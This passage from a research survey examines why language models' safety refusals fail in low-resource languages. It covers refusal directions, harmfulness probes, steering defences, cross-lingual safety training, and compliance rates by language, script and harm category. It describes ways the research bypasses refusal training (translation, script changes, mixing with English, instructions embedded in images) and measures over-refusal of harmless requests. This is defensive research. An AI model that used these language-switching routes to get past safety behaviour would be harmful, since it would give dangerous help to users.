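where τ sets how strongly the loss responds to differences between the singular values. For two languages whose vectors have cosine c, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c) when c is not negative. With τ = 0.2, the loss is 0.69 when c is 0, 0.07 when c is 0.5 and about 0.001 when c is 1. Vectors pointing in exactly opposite directions would also have the lowest loss, but translations that start out fairly similar should move closer together.

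The researchers combined this loss with DPO, a form of preference tuning. They used 2,835 requests with safe and unsafe answers in English. For the other nine languages, they used only translations of the requests. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o judged safe.

| Model | Training | English | Swahili | Kurdish | Average of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 93.3% | 6.1% | 12.2% | 59.6% |
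| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 99.4% | 7.2% | 17.2% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO and consistency loss | 99.4% | 92.8% | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None added | 95.6% | 94.4% | 18.9% | 81.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | DPO | 95.0% | 90.9% | 16.6% | 81.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | DPO and consistency loss | 98.3% | 95.6% | 95.0% | 96.8% |

Training Qwen in English alone hardly changed its share of safe answers in Swahili, while adding the loss raised that share by 86 percentage points. In 20 sampled test cases, adding the loss also made the representations of translations uniformly similar, which DPO alone had not done. In five languages outside the training set, unsafe answers to Deng and colleagues' requests fell from 3.6% with DPO alone to 0.5% with the loss added.

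Bu and colleagues' results are good evidence that the loss improves safety scores, but less direct evidence about refusal directions. The loss makes the hidden states of translated requests nearly collinear. If every Swahili hidden state became the same multiple of its English counterpart, the refusal directions would be parallel too. Near-collinearity does not guarantee parallel refusal directions, because harmfulness may account for only a small part of each hidden state. Bu and colleagues did not report the refusal directions before and after training.

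Some of the safe answers also seem to come from poorer understanding. After training, Qwen often answered low-resource requests in English or replied that it did not understand them. It responded to one harmful Swahili question by asking for it to be rephrased in English or another language. Its score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 55.2% to 52.7%. A stricter loss that directly maximised the cosines between translations raised the share of safe answers to 98.1% but lowered the knowledge score to 45.9%.

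The starting figure for Swahili may also overstate the harm, since the model's answers before this training were sometimes nonsense. On Deng and colleagues' requests, where the grader could mark an answer as invalid instead of unsafe, 30.8% of Qwen's Swahili answers were unsafe before training. After training, 25.1% were unsafe with DPO and 0.6% with the added loss.

The accuracy of the translations made little difference to safety. When the researchers damaged 30% of them by cutting them short or inserting irrelevant text, 96.6% of answers were still safe, but the knowledge score fell to 45.8%. They conclude that safety is a broad property of meaning that survives some noise. The model may instead have learned to be cautious in certain languages without matching meanings closely. Testing it on harmless Swahili requests could distinguish the two explanations, because a model that had become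 cautious in Swahili would often decline requests that a model that had learned to match meanings should answer.

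## Requests that are represented as harmful but not refused

Harmful requests in a language may score higher on the refusal direction than harmless ones, yet still too low to trigger a refusal. The model then encodes information about the harm but answers anyway. Aziz and colleagues argue that this explains many failures in low-resource languages, while other researchers argue that models represent harm poorly in those languages. Which explanation is right affects what a tester should measure, because measures of separation can detect a poor representation but not scores that are too low to trigger a refusal.

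### Refusals and harmfulness scores in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues gave three models the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). They used GPT-4o-mini to classify each reply as a refusal or not.

| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, medium-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource |
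|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

In most low-resource languages, the models still refused harmful requests much more often than harmless ones. Qwen was an exception in Amharic and Yoruba, where its refusals hardly depended on whether a request was harmful. It refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones in Amharic, and 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones in Yoruba.

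The judge agreed with human raters on 92.5% of 600 replies in low-resource languages. When they disagreed, the judge usually counted a reply as a refusal when the human did not, so the true refusal rates are probably somewhat lower. The judge also had instructions to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so a refusal rate of 4.4% does not mean that Qwen gave harmful help in the other 95.6% of cases.

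The researchers then computed a harmfulness score for every request, using the refusal direction pooled from the ten high-resource languages. The scores ranked harmful requests above harmless ones with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages, and even the lowest AUC was far above chance. When the researchers removed this direction from the hidden states at one middle layer, refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models.

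In all three models, however, harmful requests had lower average scores in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Adding the direction back to Qwen's hidden states restored many refusals, and the low-resource languages needed more of it, which fits the idea that their scores start too far below the threshold. The AUC is stronger evidence that the model had represented the harm, because adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests too.

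### A high AUC with a low refusal rate

Suppose that harmfulness scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and that the model refuses any request scoring above 3.5. If harmful requests average μ_H and harmless ones μ_N, then

AUC = Φ((μ_H − μ_N) / √2)

refusal rate = Φ(μ_H − 3.5)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The √2 is the standard deviation of the difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one.

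| | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmful requests | 6 | 3 |
| Average score, harmless requests | 1 | −1 |
| AUC | 0.9998 | 0.998 |
| Harmful requests refused | 99% | 31% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.6% | almost none |

A tester who looked only at the AUC would judge the model safe in the second language, although it answers 69% of harmful requests in that language. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so it stays the same when every score falls by the same amount. Silhouette scores and the distance between the two averages have the same weakness, so good separation alone can wrongly suggest that the model is safe.

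The harmful average falls in this example because the midpoint between the two groups drops from 3.5 to 1 and the gap between them narrows from 5 to 4. The lower midpoint alone would put the harmful average at 3.5 and cut the refusal rate for harmful requests to 50%, whereas with only the narrower gap the average would be 5.5 and the model would still refuse 98%. Most of the failure therefore comes from the shift that all requests share. If the threshold for the second language were 1 instead of 3.5, the model would refuse 98% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones.

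Real AUCs are often lower than 0.998, and a new threshold helps less when they are. Under the same assumptions, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a gap of about 1.5. Even with the threshold halfway between the groups, the model would refuse only 77% of harmful requests and would wrongly refuse 23% of harmless ones. An AUC just above 0.85 therefore shows that the representation contains some information about harm, but not that it is as good as the representation in English.

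### Resetting the threshold with a few examples

If the scores are usable but too low, a few labelled requests should be enough to find a better threshold. Aziz and colleagues built a defence on this idea. They project a request's hidden state onto ten directions from the high-resource languages, and a simple classifier turns the result into one score. They set the classifier's threshold using up to 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language. The method adds the refusal direction to the hidden states when the classifier labels a request as harmful and removes that direction otherwise, without changing the model's weights.

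They measure success by selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points. With 32 examples of each kind, their method's selectivity averaged 54.5 across the six low-resource languages. Two earlier steering methods given the same data, CAST and AdaSteer, reached 33.6 and 6.8. Without any defence, the models averaged 34.0, so CAST gave no improvement. AdaSteer did much worse, mainly because it made the models refuse more than half of the harmless requests.

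The results differ widely by model. For the harmful requests that the classifier labelled correctly, the last column of the table gives the share that the model still did not refuse after the method added the direction.

| Model | Selectivity, no defence | Defence without target-language examples | Defence with 32 examples of each kind | Still not refused, among those labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
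| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 | 39% |

Without target-language examples, the defence made Llama worse. In Khmer, it refused 25.3% of harmful requests, down from 44.8%. If scores are lower in Khmer, a threshold set on high-resource languages would be too high, and the classifier would label many harmful requests as harmless. The method would then remove the direction, making a refusal even less likely.

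In Gemma, the low scores explain the failures well. Once the classifier recognised a harmful request and the method raised its score, the model nearly always refused. In Qwen and Llama, low scores cannot be the whole explanation. The method adds the upper quartile of harmful scores minus the lower quartile of harmless scores, both taken from the high-resource languages. In the worked example this is about 6.3, which would raise the second language's harmful average from 3 to 9.3, well above the English average of 6. Yet Qwen and Llama still failed to refuse about a third of the requests whose scores were raised this way. In Amharic, Qwen failed to refuse 52% of all harmful requests after the method had added the direction.

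The direction may have less effect on the later layers when the text is in Amharic. The push may also have been too strong and produced garbled text, which the judge would have counted as a non-refusal. Reading a sample of these replies would help distinguish the two explanations.

The researchers also checked whether the defence damaged other abilities. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test changed by less than one point on average. But the test offers four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, and Qwen scored only 26% to 28% in the four languages tested. Its scores therefore had little room to fall. It is also unclear how a model that scores so low in Amharic can rank harmful Amharic requests so well. The ranking may depend on a few telling words or the typical form of a harmful request, rather than on the meaning of the whole request. The test may also understate the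 models' knowledge, since Gemma scored only 29% in Swahili but refused 86% of harmful Swahili requests.

### Probes that detect harm where refusals fail

Ifebi and colleagues found a similar mismatch using pairs of requests that differ only in the harmful phrase. They trained a probe in each language, rather than using a direction from other languages, and tested it on requests it had not seen. In the three highest-resource tiers of languages, the probes reached an AUC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onward. Refusals were already failing in the third tier, which consists of Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili.

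Each language had four kinds of prompt: a plain translation, a translation in another script, a mixture with English, and a repeated translation. The second and third tiers each have four languages, which gives 16 combinations of language and prompt type per tier. Llama and Aya mostly refused in 12 of the 16 combinations in the second tier but in only 5 in the third. Qwen mostly refused in 14 in the second tier and 8 in the third. The probes showed no comparable decline.

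In the lowest tier, the probes failed too, with AUC falling close to chance for Yoruba and Zulu in the late layers of all three models. Lowering a threshold for these languages would make the model refuse harmful and harmless requests almost equally often. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that models need a better representation of harm in such languages, whereas in the third tier the signal exists but is too weak along the refusal direction.

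Even with matched pairs, the probes may have relied on particular words. If GPT-5.4 often replaced harmful phrases with words such as "encouraging" or "support", a probe could do well by recognising those words.

The researchers also compared the harm signal at the end of the request with the refusal signal at the tokens that follow it, across languages. If the harm signal drives refusal, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. The correlation between the two was 0.53 in Qwen, but −0.79 in Aya and −0.68 in Llama. The two signals are therefore at least partly separate, but the differing signs make it hard to find one account of refusal that fits all three models.

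### Faults in the representation and in how it is read

*Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when a fault lies in the representation of a request and when it lies in how the model reads that representation. A "fiber" is a set of requests with the same intent, such as a request and its translations. The "reader" is the set of weights that turns a hidden state into a score. Ideally, every request in a fiber would get the same score.

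Suppose harm adds (1, 0) to a hidden state and the reader has weights (1, 0), so the score is the state's first entry. The table shows three ways changing the language could shift the hidden state.

| Where the fault lies | Shift from changing the language | Effect on the score | Weights that cancel the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the reading | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | (1, 0.75) |
| In the reading, but the repair is unstable | (−0.6, 0.01) | −0.6 | (1, 60) |
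| In the representation | (−0.6, 0) | −0.6 | None |

The score falls by 0.6 in every case, so refusals alone don't distinguish the cases. When the shift is (−0.6, 0.8), the weights (1, 0.75) still give harm a score of 1, but the language now contributes −0.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. When the shift is (−0.6, 0.01), cancelling it takes a weight of 60 on the second entry, and a random error of only 0.05 in that entry would change the score by 3, three times the effect of harm. When the shift is (−0.6, 0), the language moves the hidden state along the same line as harm does, so any weights that make the score depend on harm also make it depend on the language.

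Ahnouch and Elaachak summarise this with the smallest effect that language can have on the score under any reader that keeps the response to harm at 1:

χ = min ‖Bᵀr‖  subject to  r · w = 1

Here w is the harm direction, r is the reader and the columns of B are the shifts that language can cause. In the example, χ is 0 in the first two cases and 0.6 in the last. The length of the weights that achieve the minimum then shows whether a repair is stable. In simulated data, all three cases had identical original scores by construction. New weights, chosen to preserve accuracy, reduced the effect of language by 71% when the fault lay in the reading, by 13% when the repair was unstable, and not at all when the fault lay in the representation.

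This account assumes one threshold for all languages. If every Swahili request shifts by (−0.6, 0), no reader can remove the shift, but lowering the threshold by 0.6 for Swahili alone would fix the refusals. Aziz and colleagues' calibration does something similar, which is feasible because a model's hidden states clearly identify the language. A separate threshold stops working when the shift varies between requests. If the shift ranged from 0 to −1 along the harm direction, some harmful requests would score no higher than harmless ones do in English, and lowering the threshold to catch them would cause more refusals of harmless requests.

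No one has yet used the framework to identify the fault in a model that refuses requests. Its one test on real hidden states used a sentence encoder and 300 ordinary sentences in several languages. Adjusting the weights reduced the effect of language on the score by 7% in the languages used to fit them and by 13% in others. Exactly cancelling that effect made the score nearly useless, which is the unstable case. Qwen's failures after the added push also suggest that the later layers of a chat model do more than compare one score with a threshold.

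### Weak or unused representations

Part of the conflict comes from what researchers measure. Wang and colleagues blame weak separation, because the harmful requests that models answered lay between the harmful and harmless groups in their plots. A downward shift could produce a similar plot even when the groups are well separated. In the worked example, the second language's harmful average of 3 lies between the English averages of 1 and 6, although its AUC is nearly perfect. Wang and colleagues' silhouette scores also do not explain the largest difference in behaviour, because Llama's score is higher in Yoruba (0.32), where it answers most harmful requests, than in German (0.22), where it refuses nearly all of them.

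Angles and magnitudes can also look poor when the ranking is good. Suppose harmful and harmless requests are 10 units apart along the English direction in English but 1 unit apart in another language, so 10% of the signal remains. If the scores in that language have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, the AUC is still 0.92. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* finds that usually less than 10% of the English signal remains, which is compatible with good ranking unless the remainder is negative.

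Measured refusal rates also depend on the grader, at least outside the low-resource languages. On the same translated requests, Wang and colleagues found that Llama complied with 29% in Korean, while Aziz and colleagues counted 49.5% as not refused. When Aziz and colleagues used another grader, PolyGuard, that figure fell to about 4%. The Korean failures are therefore too uncertain to support either explanation. PolyGuard does not cover the low-resource languages. Another grader, Qwen3Guard, covers four of them, and using it changed the models' average refusal rates for harmful requests in those languages by less than four percentage points.

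Some of the remaining conflict comes from the choice of languages. Aziz et al. and Ifebi et al. both find usable information about harm in Swahili, and their results diverge mainly for Yoruba. Differences in the layers measured may explain this divergence. Aziz et al. measured Llama at layer 10 of 32 and Qwen at layer 15 of 28, while the probes came close to chance only in late layers. A signal present halfway through the model and gone near the end would fit both results.

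A more substantial disagreement is over which harmless requests to use for comparison. Aziz et al. used ordinary instructions, which differ from harmful requests in more than harm. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, a reply to them, Balani and Panda found that prompt length alone separated harmful from harmless requests in similar sets with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.53 when the harmless requests resembled the harmful ones. In Qwen, English probes worked best at layer 13 for the ordinary instructions and at layer 23 for the look-alikes, which suggests that telling the look-alikes from harmful requests takes more processing. Balani and Panda argue that a new threshold can restore refusals even when the signal is weak, so successful recalibration does not show that the representation is intact.

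The AUCs for look-alike requests in Qwen were 0.79 in Swahili and 0.56 in Amharic. Under the normal model, the best possible threshold would classify about 71% of each kind of request correctly in Swahili and 54% in Amharic, compared with 50% for guessing. If these figures are right, recalibration would help somewhat in Swahili and hardly at all in Amharic when people ask harmless questions that sound dangerous. The paper calls the 200 harmful prompts "safe requests", probably by mistake, since they come from XSTest, which includes 200 unsafe prompts as a contrast to its safe ones.

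The probes in this reply were trained only on English, whereas Ifebi and colleagues trained theirs in each language. Both studies used Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, and both included Swahili, where the English probes did worse. Harm may therefore be detectable in Swahili, but along a different direction than in English. The two studies also used different requests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

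A small model may also understand too little of the request for either explanation to fit well. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. They gave fewer harmful answers in those languages because more of their replies were unusable, not because they refused more. Commercial models and models with at least 27 billion parameters refused at least 55% of requests in every language. The studies of geometry discussed here used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the failures they found may partly reflect poor comprehension that larger models have overcome.

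Low scores best explain most of Gemma's failures on ordinary test requests, and probably some of other models' failures in Swahili and similar languages. For Amharic look-alikes and for Yoruba and Zulu in late layers, the representation itself seems too weak. Qwen's and Llama's failures after the added push fit neither explanation well.

Running the few-shot defence on carefully translated look-alike requests would test whether the representation captures harmfulness or mostly wording. If it captures harmfulness, selectivity should stay near its level for ordinary requests once the threshold is set correctly. If the earlier AUCs mostly reflected wording, the defence would refuse harmful and harmless requests at similar rates at any threshold.

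## Which languages, scripts and subjects the predictions get right and wrong

A tester can rank languages by how likely safety behaviour is to fail in them without measuring a model's hidden states, using how much text each language has online, how closely it is related to other languages or which script it uses. The subject of a request may matter too. Measuring hidden states is worthwhile only if it catches failures that these simpler predictors miss. In recent tests, the simpler predictors missed many failures, and a predictor that worked well for one model often failed for another.

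### Amount of text

Neuwinger and colleagues turned 200 harmful English requests from the HarmBench benchmark into about 2,900 variants in each of 60 languages. Eight open models answered them, and another model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, judged which answers were harmful. The table shows the harmful compliance rates of five of the eight models, with languages ordered very roughly from most to least text online.

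| Language | Qwen3.5-27B | Apertus-v1.5-8B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Apertus-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 8.0% | 5.3% |
| Spanish | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| Chinese | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| Hungarian | 0.3% | 1.1% | 21.9% | 1.2% | 24.0% |
| Bengali | 0.2% | 3.4% | 25.1% | 14.0% | 18.2% |
| Albanian | 0.3% | 1.7% | 25.8% | 4.0% | 15.2% |
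| Galician | 0.5% | 1.4% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| Basque | 0.6% | 4.3% | 18.2% | 5.7% | 14.5% |
| Amharic | 0.6% | 3.7% | 7.8% | 9.6% | 9.0% |
| Yoruba | 0.7% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 16.0% | 10.9% |
| Zulu | 1.2% | 9.0% | 15.2% | 7.6% | 7.1% |

The amount of text in a language predicts Apertus-v1.5-8B's safety failures well. Its four worst languages are Yoruba, Hausa (11.1% of harmful requests answered), Zulu and Swahili (8.4%), which all have very little text, and it answered about 1% or less in most well-resourced languages. Qwen3.5-27B also did worst in Zulu and Hausa, but it answered so few harmful requests in any language that the ranking hardly matters. It answered only 0.6% in Amharic and Basque, which shows that a model can be safe in a language with little text.

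The predictor does much worse for the other models. Olmo-3.1-32B complied with about 25% of requests in Albanian and Bengali and nearly as many in Greek and Latvian, but only 8% in Amharic, which has far less text than any of them. Apertus-70B did worst in Hungarian and complied less in Zulu than in Spanish.

The amount of Albanian text online cannot explain why models such as Olmo and Qwen differ so much in Albanian, just as the amount of Estonian text online cannot explain the differences between models in Enevoldsen and colleagues' mathematics tests. The amount of Albanian text in each model's training data might explain part of the difference. The developers of Olmo and Apertus have published their training data, so researchers could check by counting the text in each language.

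The rates also depend on the judge. Neuwinger and colleagues had a second judge, Llama Guard, reassess a sample of answers from Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.53 in English but only 0.31 in low-resource languages. Most disagreements were over partial or ambiguous answers that only the first judge counted as harmful. Because of this disagreement, and because all the variants in a language come from the same 200 requests, differences of a few points between languages mean little, though Olmo's 18-point gap between Albanian and Amharic is harder to dismiss.

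Llama-3.3-70B's results are easier to interpret alongside its refusals of harmless requests, which use the same wording as the harmful ones but have a harmless subject. In Dutch it answered 0.4% of harmful requests but refused 27.8% of harmless ones. In Japanese it answered 14.5% of harmful requests and refused only 0.7% of harmless ones. The same trade-off appears across languages, with the model refusing an average of 16% of harmless requests in the six languages where it answered 1% or fewer of the harmful ones, and about 2% in the seven where it answered 11% or more. A second set of requests gave the same contrast between Dutch and Japanese.

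We would expect this pattern if Japanese requests, both harmful and harmless, had lower harmfulness scores than Dutch ones. The harmless requests were not the same in every language, which may explain some of the difference. Both languages have plenty of text, so counting web pages would not predict this failure, but measuring hidden states might.

### Training on templates and testing on other languages

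Neuwinger and colleagues also trained models to refuse in 44 languages and tested them in 16 more. To keep a language model from refusing to translate the harmful requests, they had it first replace the harmful phrase with a labelled gap, as in "How can I hide [item] from my family?" The model translated this harmless sentence, then filled the gap directly in the new language. Filling it with a weapon gave an example to refuse, while filling it with a birthday present gave an example to answer. A different model checked that each request was fluent and that the harmful ones were still harmful.

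The researchers expanded 2,000 English requests in this way. They mixed the resulting refusals and helpful answers with a larger amount of general instruction data and trained the models to imitate them. They then preference-tuned each model on pairs of its own answers. The table gives harmful compliance rates before and after both steps on the HarmBench variants, which were not used in training. The last column covers harmless requests in languages other than English.

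| Model | Harmful answered, 43 trained languages (without English) | Harmful answered, 16 other languages | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 10.3% → 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 4.5% → 5.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 2.7% → 19.8% |

Refusals therefore spread well beyond the languages in the training set. Apertus also refused fewer harmless requests, so general caution does not explain its result. Olmo's improvement is less convincing because it came to refuse about a fifth of harmless requests outside English. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because human raters agreed that a request was harmless only 65% of the time.

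Several of the 16 languages have close relatives in the training set. Galician is close to Portuguese, and Bosnian is nearly identical to Croatian. But a language did not need a relative there for Llama's compliance to fall. It fell from 29.2% to 1.5% in Basque, which has no known living relatives, and from 21.3% to 2.2% in Georgian, which is unrelated to any of the trained languages and has its own script.

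Training on a related language did not always reduce compliance much, either. Zulu belongs to the same family as Swahili, which was in the training set, but Apertus's compliance in Zulu fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%. In Hausa it fell from 11.1% to 6.9%. Without these two languages, Apertus's average for the untrained languages would be 1.4%, close to the 1.1% for the trained ones. The most likely explanation is that Apertus processes Zulu and Hausa too poorly to represent the requests as similar to those it was trained to refuse.

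### Related languages

Relatedness between languages predicts Olmo-3.1-32B's failures better than the amount of text in each language does. Galician has much less text than Hungarian, but the model complied with 4.8% of harmful requests in Galician and 21.9% in Hungarian. In all seven Romance languages tested, including Galician and Catalan, the compliance rate was 2.4% to 6.7%. In Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, whose speakers can understand one another, it was 13.3% to 14.4%.

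Closeness to English in particular matters less. Olmo complied with 16.1% of harmful requests in Icelandic, which is related to English, but only 3.0% in Chinese, which is not. A language seems to benefit from being well-resourced or from having a close relative that is.

*Lost in Translation?* argues that safety declines with distance from English. The researchers gave three models 280 prompts in English and five Indian languages. They report how many replies were refusals and how many were harmful, averaged over the models. The last column of the table shows the replies that were neither.

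| Language | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

The researchers contrast these results with refusal rates of 81% to 86% in French, German and Spanish and conclude that safety collapses in Indian languages. But the European figures come from another team's experiment, in which the English refusal rate was 82.7%, more than twice the 39.3% in the table. Most of the contrast in refusal rates therefore reflects the different experiments, and the researchers call the comparison conceptual. In their own experiment, the models refused slightly more often in Hindi than in English.

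The rise in harmful replies is better evidence because it comes from a single experiment, but it doesn't follow language distance closely either. Gujarati belongs to the same branch of the Indo-European family as Hindi and Marathi, and Kannada belongs to an unrelated family, yet their results are almost the same. Llama-3-8B also accounts for much of the rise. It gave harmful replies to more than 45% of prompts in both Gujarati and Kannada, so the other two models must have averaged about 10% or less.

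In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) ran a more controlled test of transfer between 12 European languages. They removed the refusal direction from two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so that any later refusals would come from the new training. They then preference-tuned the models on different combinations of languages from their own dataset, RefusEU.

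Training in English alone did not make the models reliably safe in the other languages, even for the same categories of harm. The shortfall was largest in the less-resourced languages, particularly in the larger model. Training in all 12 languages worked best and hardly affected scores on a general knowledge test. However, the full set had 34,668 examples and the English set had 2,889, so some of the advantage may come from the larger amount of data. Relatedness did matter here, as the compliance rates for Polish and Czech tended to rise and fall together from one training set to another, and so did those for Portuguese and Spanish.

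This training also helped in languages from outside Europe. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public RefusEU model on Deng and colleagues' harmful requests in nine languages other than English, eight of them from outside Europe. The model answered almost none of the requests, while the original Llama-3.1-8B had answered 3.3%. Neuwinger and colleagues do not report how often the RefusEU model refused harmless requests, so it may simply have become more cautious in every language.

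### Script

Sharing the Latin alphabet with English does little to help safety behaviour transfer to a language. Olmo-3.1-32B complied with 25.8% of harmful requests in Albanian and 23.8% in Latvian, which both use the Latin alphabet, but with 5.7% in Russian and 3.0% in Chinese.

Hindi and Urdu are a better test, because they are very similar in everyday speech but use different scripts. Compliance was higher in Urdu in seven of the eight models, but usually by only one or two percentage points. The largest differences were in Olmo (18.5% in Hindi and 24.0% in Urdu) and Llama-3.3-70B (5.6% and 9.6%). Urdu also has less text online and a partly different formal vocabulary, so script may explain only some of the difference.

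Ifebi and colleagues found that rewriting text in another script changes how often models refuse, and that the effect depends more on the script than on how well-resourced the language is. The total amount of text in a language stays the same when the script changes, so it cannot be the only cause of the difference. The amount in each script may still matter, so a tester should count a language's text separately for each script its speakers use online.

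### Local content and kinds of harm

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* uses LoDNA, a dataset that Oppong and colleagues built because translated requests lack local content. It extends Do-Not-Answer, an English set of requests that models should refuse, to Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the requests, then rewrote each one with local references and phrasing. For Twi, they also took English prompts from a community project and adapted them to Ghana.

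Local content made almost no difference to how likely the models were to begin with a standard refusal. The average probability was 1.05% for the literal translations and 1.15% for the localised versions. Probabilities this low had little room to fall. The measure also misses refusals in an unexpected language, and some models switched languages. The study does not report how often the models gave harmful help.

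Neuwinger and colleagues' larger test suggests that local content affects which requests succeed more than how many do. In 12 languages, they filled the same templates with either generic or local items and kept the rest of the wording fixed. Apertus-8B complied with 11.2% of the generic requests and 13.1% of the local ones, while Olmo-3.1-32B complied with 14.0% and 13.3%. Of the harmful tasks that succeeded in at least one version, only 40% to 45% succeeded in both. Tests on translated requests would therefore miss many of the failures.

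Averages can also hide large effects in single languages. Apertus-v1.5-8B complied with 1.9% of translated requests and 1.8% of localised ones overall, but the rates were 11.1% and 38.6% respectively in Hausa, and 3.7% and 17.2% in Amharic. Only some of the requests had localised versions, and the model may have been more likely to answer those requests anyway. In the second set of requests, which did not include Hausa, the Amharic rate was about 7% for both translated and localised versions.

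Compliance also depends on the kind of harm, in ways that differ between models:

| Kind of harm | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-4-31B | Apertus-8B | Apertus-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 17.0% | 11.6% | 25.1% | 11.6% |
| Cybercrime | 19.2% | 6.1% | 8.8% | 24.9% |
| Chemical and biological | 14.1% | 1.3% | 7.3% | 18.2% |
| Harassment and bullying | 6.0% | 0.7% | 3.8% | 2.3% |

Harassment had the lowest rate in all seven models for which Neuwinger and colleagues give these figures. The category with the highest rate varied between models, even between the two sizes of Apertus. The gaps between categories are as large as many of the gaps between languages. However, the rates are averages over all 60 languages, so they do not show whether a model is weak on cybercrime in Bengali but not in Greek.

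There is even less evidence for specialist fields such as medicine and law. The breakdowns by harm have no category for either. A dangerous medical answer can come from an ordinary question about a dose, which a model should answer correctly instead of refusing. Word vectors trained on medical text aligned poorly with those trained on parliamentary text, even within well-resourced languages, so good alignment on everyday sentences may not extend to medical ones. It is unknown whether refusals also weaken on medical requests.

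### Models that look safe because they do not understand

A model that misunderstands a harmful request may give a useless answer, which a study will count as safe if it records only harmful answers. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, call this "safety-by-failure". They ran tests in 12 languages on models that accept text and images. In one test, the harmful request was in the text and the image was plain black. In another, the text was harmless and told the model to follow an instruction written in the image.

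Two of the models, PALO and Parrot, learned most of their multilingual skills late in training, largely from translated instructions. They gave fewer harmful answers in their weaker languages, but they also refused less often there. When the request was in the image, they usually followed it in English but could rarely read it in other scripts. The third model, Qwen3-VL, had multilingual data in every stage of training. It refused a substantial share of requests in all the languages. It gave the fewest harmful answers in English and the most in the languages that had seemed safest in the other two models.

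Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to how deeply multilingual data is integrated into training. Qwen3-VL differs from the other two models in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate that cause. But the comparison shows that a language's ranking can reverse when a model understands that language better.

Neuwinger and colleagues' results for Olmo look similar. The 7-billion-parameter version complied with 4.1% of requests in Welsh and 5.4% in Armenian, among its lowest rates in any language. The newer 32-billion-parameter version was less safe in these two languages, which have little text, with rates of 13.3% and 9.3%. It was safer in languages with plenty of text, as the rate fell from 38.6% to 15.4% in Korean and from 34.1% to 17.9% in Ukrainian. The rise was larger in Amharic, where safety training that included the language raised the smaller model's compliance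 from 5.8% to 23.1%. The training examples also included answers to harmless Amharic requests, so the model may have learned to give usable answers in Amharic before it learned which requests to refuse. Reading the answers from before and after training would show whether this happened.

One way to detect false reassurance is to set aside the replies that are neither refusals nor harmful, and calculate the harmful share of the rest:

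harmful / (harmful + refused)

Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 5 of 100 requests in each of two languages, but refuses 90 in the first language and only 10 in the second. The ordinary compliance rate is 5% in both. The new figure, which counts only harmful replies and refusals, is 5/95, or about 5%, in the first language and 5/15, or about 33%, in the second.

In *Lost in Translation?*, this figure is 11% for English, 12% for Hindi, 20% for Marathi, 25% for Assamese and 50% for both Gujarati and Kannada. Marathi and Assamese looked equally safe by their harmful replies alone, but the models refused less in Assamese. Some replies were neither refusals nor harmful. In one example, a model answered a Kannada request for help with a phishing email by giving facts about the Kannada language. The study treats such replies as mainly a problem outside English, but they also made up 56% of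 its English replies. A large share of them is therefore not enough to show that a model failed to understand, and a tester would also need to ask it simple harmless questions in the same language.

### The predictors compared

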